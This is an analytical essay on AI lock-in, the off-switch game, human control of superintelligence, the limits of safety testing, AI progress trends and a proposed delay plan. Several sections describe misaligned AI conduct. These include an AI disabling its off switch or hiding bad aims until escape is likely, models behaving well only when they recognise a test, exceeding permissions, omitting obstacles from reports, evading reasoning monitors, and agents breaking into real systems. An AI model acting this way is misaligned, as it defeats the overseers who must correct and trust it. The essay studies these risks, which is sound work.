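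The figures in the table depend on the copies failing independently. If a single cause, such as a faulty update or a successful hack, could ruin all of them at once, more copies would not help. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each year, the average time before they are all ruined is at most 10,000 years, however many copies the regime keeps. It could use different designs in different places to make shared faults rarer, but it would have to anticipate those faults. A forecast of trillions of years assumes that the yearly risk from all unforeseen causes is less than one in a trillion, and nobody has the evidence to support that.

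A frozen interpreter would also struggle with new questions. A judge from 1791 who woke up today would have to learn a great deal to rule sensibly on data protection, and what he learned might change his mind about punishment. The regime would therefore have to choose between an interpreter that understands the world and one that is certain never to change. A superintelligence might be able to learn facts without revising its aims, but whether anyone can build one that reliably does so is part of the unsolved alignment problem.

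Harari also says, in the interview with Gardels, that a highly centralised AI regime, which he calls "Leninist AI", would still make terrible mistakes and have no way to correct them. That could bring the regime down, although a mistake big enough to destroy a world government might destroy humanity too.

A lock-in can also fail if the regime does not control distant settlements. Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Colonists a thousand light years away could break a rule and see no response from Earth for at least two thousand years, unless the regime had sent enforcers with them. The regime might also meet another civilisation. The founders could also include a way to amend their rules, or an expiry date.

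Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in, but he considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". That description fits the longest forecasts, but a lock-in would not need to last nearly that long to matter. If one lasted 10,000 years, people alive when it began would have no reason to hope for its end, and it would last about twice as long as written history has so far.

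### Losing one without the other

Gradual disempowerment tends to produce a world that keeps changing. Competition between firms and states causes it, and while they compete, nobody can make the rules permanent. Humans would no longer direct history, but they might regain that role if the machines' owners turned against each other or if rival AIs came to need human allies.

Bostrom argues that the main advantage of a singleton, a single world authority, is that it could stop harmful competition. Such an authority could forbid companies from replacing their human directors and stop countries from gaining by cheating. But if it were strong enough to enforce this everywhere and permanently, it could also lock in its own rules. Kulveit and colleagues want international coordination, which could be much weaker than a singleton, but the weaker it is, the more a country could gain by leaving.

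People could also impose a lock-in on each other. *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways AI could help a group seize and keep power. Engineers might make an AI system secretly loyal to one person, and it would reveal this loyalty only when it controlled enough of the army. A government might demand loyalty openly, or use AI to watch everyone. The paper also lists "successful alignment to bad values", in which the AI does exactly what its makers intended. Better alignment would make this kind of lock-in easier, because a dictator can't rely on soldiers who might have their own aims.

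If the AI was not perfectly aligned, the dictator might not stay in charge for long. Harari points out that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He thinks an AI would be the most dangerous subordinate any ruler had ever had, and that a paranoid autocrat would be very easy for it to manipulate. A lock-in that began under human orders could then continue under the AI's, and the public might never learn when the AI took control.

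Harari seems to regard rule by AI as worse than fascism. "Fascism is still human", he says in the headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). One advantage of fascist states being human is that other humans could defeat them. A fascist state with a loyal AI army and no rivals would lack that weakness. Its subjects could reasonably prefer rule by machines that might still be persuaded to change their decisions.

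## Whether humans can control something more capable than themselves

The hopes and fears described so far depend heavily on whether people could correct or switch off a machine much cleverer than they are. OpenAI's leaders and the British prime minister say that humans must keep this power, while MIRI expects them to lose it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing. He imagined keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then humans ought to feel humbled. But as MIRI argues, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, makes the same point by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

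### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game the robot wants whatever is good for the human, but isn't sure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the switch

Suppose an AI that manages a family's affairs is considering selling their house. It estimates that the sale is equally likely to be worth +10 to them (if they would rather have the money) or −8 (if they love the house). Selling at once is worth ½·10 + ½·(−8) = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits for the family to decide and they judge correctly, they allow the good sale and stop the bad one, which is worth ½·10 + ½·0 = 5 on average.

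The AI therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. It needs no rule telling it to obey, because the family knows something it doesn't, and if they press the switch, it learns that the sale was a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

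Real families make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability q, waiting is worth:

½·10·(1 − q) + ½·(−8)·q = 5 − 9q

That is more than 1 as long as q is below 4/9, or about 44%. So the AI should defer even to people whose judgement is only a little better than a coin toss. The paper's example of someone whose judgement falls below that standard is a toddler being taken to preschool in a driverless car, who it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch.

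The paper's own model of human error is more favourable than a fixed q because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, calls that kind of assumption unrealistic. With a superintelligence, people might even err mostly when the stakes are high. They could easily judge a plan to change their office hours, but not a plan to redesign the power grid.

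### An AI that is sure of itself

The figure of 4/9 applies to an AI that is completely unsure about the sale. If it instead gives the sale a probability p of being good, waiting beats acting only when:

q < 8(1 − p) / (8 + 2p)

| AI's confidence that the sale is good | Highest rate of human error at which it still waits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |
| 100% | none |

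A more capable AI would presumably predict what people want more accurately, so it would usually be near the bottom of this table, while its human judges would remain about as fallible as before. At 99% confidence, even a well-meaning AI would bypass people who made more than about one mistake in 125.

If the AI's confidence were justified, disabling its off switch would do little harm, since the family would nearly always get what they wanted. But an AI that was 99% sure and wrong half the time would behave the same way, and people want an off switch mainly to stop an AI that is confidently wrong.

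Designers can't fix this just by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. If a company built in extra doubt, its product would keep asking for permission and would have to compete with products that didn't.

They also acknowledge a limitation that matters more for a superintelligence. In the game, the AI can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human to decide. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, use that method and then choose. Suppose reading the family's old messages would reveal their true wishes to our AI but lower the value of the outcome by c. Reading them would then be worth 5 − c, which beats 5 − 9q whenever c is less than 9q. If the family were wrong 10% of the time, the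 AI should read the messages and ignore the switch whenever c is below 0.9. A superintelligence might be able to learn more about people this way than they could tell it themselves.

### An AI that wants something else

All of this assumes that the AI wants what is good for the family. Suppose instead that every sale is worth 10 to the AI, perhaps because its training rewarded it for closing deals. Selling at once gives it 10, while waiting gives it only 5 on average because the family would stop half the sales. The AI then has a reason to disable the switch, however unsure it is about what the family wants.

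The game therefore shows how a good aim and some doubt would together make an AI accept correction, but not how to give an AI that aim. MIRI calls this second problem inner alignment.

MIRI expects an AI with the wrong aim to hide that aim until it can win, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the AI values escaping human control at 10, a failed attempt at 0 and waiting at 5. If an attempt would succeed with probability s, its expected value is 10s, so the AI waits until s is above one half. Until then, it behaves just like an AI that defers out of goodwill.

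### Weaker parties that stay safe

Nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence, so people on both sides argue from more familiar relationships.

The relationship between voters and experts is one of the more hopeful precedents for controlling something more capable than ourselves. Few voters could design a vaccine or run a nuclear power station, yet elected governments regulate both. Voters are protected because experts criticise each other in public, because anyone can notice a failure such as a blackout, and because the experts don't command the police. A superintelligence might weaken all of these protections. A million copies of one system might share the same blind spot or bad goal, and people might not see the system's mistakes until it was too late to correct them.

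Company owners usually know less about the business than the managers they employ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the human to a company and the robot to its employee. Unlike an employee, they argue, a robot arrives with no interests of its own and goes wrong only because nobody can specify the right aim for every situation. This difference is less reassuring if training can give a robot aims that nobody chose.

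Shareholders rely on audits, the power to dismiss managers and, in the end, the courts to keep managers under control. At the American energy company Enron, managers hid huge debts and the auditors approved the accounts. The shares fell from about $90 in 2000 to less than $1 the following year. The right to dismiss the managers was of little use to shareholders while they didn't know anything was wrong. Prosecutors later sent several executives to prison, which they could do because the American state was much stronger than Enron.

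People compare humans and AI to parents and children in two opposite ways. If humans are the parents, AI is the child who grows up and leaves home, and parents don't control their adult children. If humans are the baby, the comparison offers some comfort, because babies get much cleverer people to look after them. Babies are safe mainly because evolution gave parents strong feelings for them, and other adults may step in when those feelings fail. Engineers would have to create something equivalent in an AI. Even then, a baby doesn't decide where the family lives, and a loving parent takes dangerous objects away. In the driverless car example, care for the toddler justifies hiding the switch. The comparison supports the hope that humans would survive, but not that they would stay in control.

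Pessimists compare humans living alongside superintelligence to animals living alongside humans. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but gorillas survive largely where people have decided to protect them. Other species are safe if people like them, find them useful or can't easily reach them, and none of them has any say in human affairs. But Kraus points out that gorillas did not make humans, whereas AI companies can test and change their systems. This gives humans an advantage as long as the tests measure the right thing.

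Voters and shareholders have help from people as capable as the experts and managers they are trying to control. Humans would probably need other AIs to give them similar help against a superintelligence. In a related experiment in 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though worse than when it was trained on correct answers. So a weak supervisor can bring out abilities it doesn't have itself. But GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead its supervisor, and the researchers could check the results because they knew the right answers. A superintelligence might try to mislead humans, and they might not be able to check its answers.

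### Why METR thought the risk was low

By 2026, AI companies were publishing long arguments for why their models were safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, running through everything a model does, is "very unlikely". If a model did have that last problem, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the models not being badly misaligned in the first place. (Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude.)

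METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

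They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that aren't public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions.

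METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and a superintelligence would not be weak. This reassurance may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders to take much of the case on trust.

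### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's results from the same autumn show how much training can improve behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will exceed its permissions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when tested without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

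Even a missing file matters, because people can correct only what they know about. If a manager asks for the year's total sales and the AI leaves out March because it couldn't find the file, the manager will see a plausible number and have no reason to object. The family in the off-switch game also needed an honest description of the sale.

The new model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading as the challenge grows. OpenAI has given a partial answer, writing of the earlier Astra that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show how well a model can evade monitoring,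 but they are weaker evidence of whether it would do so without being told to.

Knowing about a test isn't proof of bad intentions. A restaurant's cooks may recognise the health inspector and still wash their hands every day, but customers learn much less from her visit if the cooks know who she is.

### How far the results reach

Tests like these are much better at showing that a model misbehaves than at showing that it won't. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. A company that used the model for a million tasks a day could still see about 3,000 failures a day. The rule holds only if the tests resemble the real tasks.

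An AI's awareness that it is being tested can make the test even less informative. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI has hidden bad aims, and you then test it. An AI with good aims always passes, while one with bad aims passes 10% of the time when it doesn't realise it is being tested. If a bad AI never recognises the test, a pass should lower your estimate to about 2%. If it recognises the test nine times in ten and always behaves well when it does, a pass should lower your estimate only to about 19%. Repeating the test won't help much if the AI recognises every version by the same clues.

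These figures are invented, and today's models still fail tests, which is useful. Engineers found that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits, then trained a model that didn't do so in the same test. The results support the view that companies can find and correct many faults in systems of roughly the present kind. They are weak evidence about a system that could stop people from switching it off, because no tested model has been in that position, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

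### What would change minds

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during testing. Both sides of the debate over human control found support for their views in these break-ins.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) regard the incidents as mainly security failures. They say that known methods would have prevented the most prominent one, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also note that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, which fits their expectation that dangers will become apparent gradually. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI, given enough investment, though they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

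Yudkowsky, Soares and a colleague review many of the same events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) and, as the title suggests, see them as bringing humanity closer to extinction. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), gives some support to both sides. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

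The incidents can do little to settle the dispute, because both sides already expected weak AIs to misbehave noticeably. The two sides disagree about whether people will still notice misbehaviour, and be able to do anything about it, when AIs are much stronger. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests companies report.

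A fairer test would be one on which optimists and pessimists predict different results. One team could secretly train harmful aims into models, and a second team could try to find them. They could repeat this with each new generation of AI. If the second team found 19 of 20 planted aims in four generations running, pessimists would have some reason to think oversight can keep up. If it found 19, then 17, then 12, then 6, optimists would have a reason to worry, even if no AI had yet done serious damage. Pessimists should also be impressed if researchers could examine a model's inner workings and correctly predict how it would behave in situations unlike any in its training.

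Optimists about human control should change their minds if an AI passed every test and then did serious harm at a company that had taken all the recommended precautions, because they could no longer blame carelessness.

None of this would be conclusive, because planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and a good record with four generations might not extend to a fifth that was far more capable. Still, a falling success rate would be a warning people could act on before anything went badly wrong. Companies could announce in advance which result would make them stop training stronger models. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability will need a threshold like this, because a perplexity score doesn't measure whether anyone can still correct the model.

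## Whether the transition leaves time to adapt

A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. In earlier stages of civilisation, they usually had plenty. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Britain appointed its first professional factory inspectors in 1833, after two generations of children had worked in mills. The delay was shameful, but the remedy still fitted the problem because mills exploited children in much the same way in 1833 as in 1800. If AI changes faster than people can notice a fault, agree on a remedy and apply it, their remedies may be out of date before they take effect.

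### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a large set of software tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

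p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of 27 hours will fail half the tasks that take people 27 hours, though it may finish the others in much less time. If b were 1, the same AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, so two more years at the same rate would take the horizon to 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for a person.

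The table shows how far the horizon would move while people dealt with a problem.

| Time needed to correct a problem | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold |
| Six months | 3-fold |
| One year | 10-fold |
| 39 months | About 2,000-fold |

The European Union took about 39 months to get its AI Act from proposal to law. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system the original draft had barely considered. AI was also improving more slowly then. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It forecast that the tenfold pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, as companies reached the limit of how much computing power they could shift to reinforcement learning. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

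### How far to trust the trend

The trend holds up well when other people redo the calculations. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some of them failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But with a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

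Equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard for AI to achieve, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but it casts less doubt on recent progress because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

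A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble most human work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train AI by trial and error. AIs did much worse on the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AIs designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

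The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that OpenAI's staff could rely on AI for tasks of about 12 minutes.

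If real work always lagged behind the benchmarks by a factor of 33, it would be only five doublings, or 18 months, behind, which would give people little extra time to adapt. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, people have considerably longer. But four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and Naam acknowledges that some of the tasks staff gave the AI may have been impossible.

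### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slower transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word allows for enormous effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own.

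They argue that after an invention, firms must still turn the new method into products, and people must then reorganise their work around them, which has usually taken decades. Electric motors did little for factory productivity at first, because owners used them to turn the long shafts that had run off a steam engine. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory. Such delays give people time to find out what goes wrong.

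Narayanan has since applied the argument to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research AI now does. He points to software, where AI can now write nearly all of the code at many companies. These companies still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, though people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete. It is unclear whether their customers are better off, and some of the companies have code that is harder to maintain and staff who are burning out.

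Narayanan expects the same pattern elsewhere. People can give AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and humans will do the work between those tasks that nobody can easily describe. This would leave a human bottleneck, which he thinks is good because it keeps people in a position to supervise.

The software industry is good evidence that automating tasks does not necessarily transform an economy. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck will last, since employers will pay AI companies well to remove it. Narayanan makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors with no human involved. He thinks this is where people could lose control of AI, and that governments should regulate the loop itself.

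The disagreement is therefore largely about AI research, where companies can adopt new systems much faster than, for example, hospitals can. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day the model finishes training, while a hospital that buys a new system has to train its nurses, satisfy its regulator and connect the system to old records.

### When AI does the research

METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. It also says that much of the evidence Anthropic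 redacted had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, the AI forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) is much more confident than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires each round of AI improving AI to produce a larger gain than the last. If each improvement makes possible another one 80% as large, progress tails off and the total gain is five times the first improvement. If each improvement is instead 10% larger than the last, the gains keep growing until something else, such as the supply of chips, stops them. The speed of progress could double in either case.

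Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for the explosive case is thin. He gives it about a 20% chance of producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

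If full automation comes in 2040, most democracies will hold three or four national elections first, so voters can replace a government that gets its AI policy wrong with one that does better. If Kokotajlo is right, some democracies will not hold any national elections before it comes. The forecasts change too much for anyone to plan confidently for either case. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025 and has now moved them earlier, to between September 2027 and September 2028. Erdil and Kokotajlo at least agree that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

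The public might not notice the most important part of this change. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies could use their most capable systems internally to speed up research long before releasing them. Staff might let AI systems choose experiments, then interpret the results, then design the next model, with each step looking like a sensible way to save time, while outsiders were still debating the last public model. This would hand over AI research rather than government, but it could determine what kind of AI governments had to deal with.

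Customers, courts and regulators would not slow this technology as they usually do, because they would not come into contact with it. METR's access to Anthropic partly substitutes for that contact, but it depends on the company's consent.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to picture a hundred years of scientific and technological change happening in ten, while people think and negotiate at their usual pace. On that timescale, the 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to about 28 months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. On the first day of the actual crisis, Kennedy leaned towards an air strike, and he and his advisers took several days to settle on a blockade instead.

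AI could help people decide faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think many problems can wait until it does. A country that writes a poor law on AI-generated music can later use a better AI to help rewrite it. Waiting is dangerous when early events remove later options. Their examples include a small group seizing power, the first claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

Military AI shows why the order of decisions matters. Suppose a country lets its president command AI soldiers directly and plans to add legal safeguards in five years, when it understands the technology better. By then the president may be able to block them. If the country instead starts with soldiers that refuse illegal orders, it can still relax that rule later. So a government with little time should start with the decisions it could not reverse, even if they seem remote, and leave many of the pressing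 ones for later.

None of this depends on the exact figure of ten years. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will eventually do most research and still expect a century's worth of change to take fifty years. Most institutions could probably cope with twice the usual pace.

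### AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for gaining time. The plan is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

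| When | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two countries put nearly all AI chips under joint inspection |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same rate and at the same time |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI as able as the best human minds, and use it to work on alignment |
| 2040 | AI takes over the most basic powers of the state, and superintelligence follows soon after |

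Neither country has to trust the other. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the huge electricity use of large data centres would help them find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Each side would then let the other's auditors watch what its data centres were doing. China might agree because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be better than losing.

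The remaining 1.5% is one reason the plan doesn't recommend a longer delay. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country training AI secretly on hidden chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Agreements also break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did when America withdrew after barely two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually run on equipment too small to find.

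Life would still change quickly during the delay. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's scenario, world output grows about 200-fold over the decade, compared with 37-fold in the whole of the twentieth century by Hanson's figures. Americans would live on a "citizen's dividend" that begins at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

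Plan A therefore gains ten years for work on alignment, but far less for everything else. In two years the dividend would grow 64-fold, while parents, schools and courts tried to work out what role adults have when hardly anyone has a job. Most people's income would come from the state just as it stopped needing their work. The AI Futures Project hopes AI forecasters and advisers would help voters make good choices under these conditions. They might do so if people had already learned which ones to trust.

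In 2040, AIs that have passed every test of alignment receive what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer". A president would still set taxes, but could not stage a coup or start a nuclear war, because the AI would refuse. The purpose is to remove the dangers that made a longer delay risky, such as a broken treaty. (Alexander describes the pause before this as lasting about ten years, but a pause that begins in the mid-2030s and ends in 2040 lasts about five.)

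### The quarrel over the plan

One of the plan's sharpest critics is a consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to find fault with it. He objects that an optimistic story mixes up what its writers want with what they think they can get, so readers can't tell whether the handover is the best future the writers can imagine or a concession to politics. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and the handover takes place in 2040. Even if the experts were right, he says, ordinary people could not understand the handover and consent to it so quickly.

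He also thinks the plan exaggerates the race with China. Both governments may become cautious for domestic reasons, since American parties fear each other's use of AI and the Chinese leadership fears instability. A treaty would be stronger if it grew out of laws each country already wanted. He doubts that capabilities will turn into power as fast as the plan assumes, for much the same reason as Dean Ball: AI's effects so far have lagged well behind its abilities.

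Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he and his colleagues accept a sudden takeoff uncritically. He points to his record of public forecasts and says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research is an effect on the real world, and probably the most important kind. These are fair points about the pace of AI, but they don't explain how several billion people could consent to a handover within a year or two.

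Alexander partly answers this by saying the dates are flexible. He thinks people should let the AIs in charge wait until 2100 if they say they need that long to make superintelligence safe. But that wait would come after the handover, and the consultant wants the handover itself to be slower.

Other critics want a much longer delay. In the discussion of the plan, one reader proposed restricting what AI researchers may publish, because someone might discover a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that this would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if both governments secretly knew the method, each could use it without the other finding out. The AI Futures Project includes a longer halt, "Plan S", as an option that "might even be better than Plan A".

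The agreement looks like the weakest part of the plan. It requires an American president to accept, within a couple of years, that superintelligence is close and that cooperation with China is the answer. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect the two, and asked why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. The plan is still useful even if no one adopts all of it. Alexander estimates that work on monitoring chips takes one to two years, so governments that want the option in a crisis would have to start before they were sure they needed it.

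### The cost of waiting

A delay also costs lives if superintelligence would have saved them. Nick Bostrom works this out in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a friendly superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it then beats never building it, for them, if the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies:

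(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97%

This figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it is not an argument against delay. Bostrom finds that the best timing depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. Under many assumptions, he favours moving fast until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before putting it into full use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

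A simpler calculation gives a rough idea of how much Plan A would have to reduce the risk. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so during a ten-year delay roughly 7% of the people now alive would die and lose their chance of a very long life. If launching in 2030 carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, the delay would be worthwhile for existing people if it cut the risk below about 14%. If the risk in 2030 were only 5%, even eliminating it would not justify waiting that long. People who share Bostrom's values can therefore disagree about a delay because they estimate the risk differently.

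The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction far worse and justify a much longer wait. The calculation also gives no weight to whether people decide their own future, so a superintelligence that kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years and never consulted them would count as a complete success.

### Signs that institutions are keeping pace

Some institutions can act quickly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States did so within three days of the crash. Regulators could move this fast because they already had the legal power, knew where the aircraft were and understood what "grounded" meant. But they had failed to ground the model after the first crash, more than four months earlier.

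AI regulators would be keeping pace if they could do something similar. A good measure would be how long it takes, after a dangerous fault is discovered, for every company to stop using the faulty system. If that time fell from a year to a few weeks while AI's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, institutions would be catching up. If it stayed at a year while the horizon came to double every two months, the horizon would grow 64-fold before each fault was corrected, instead of tenfold.

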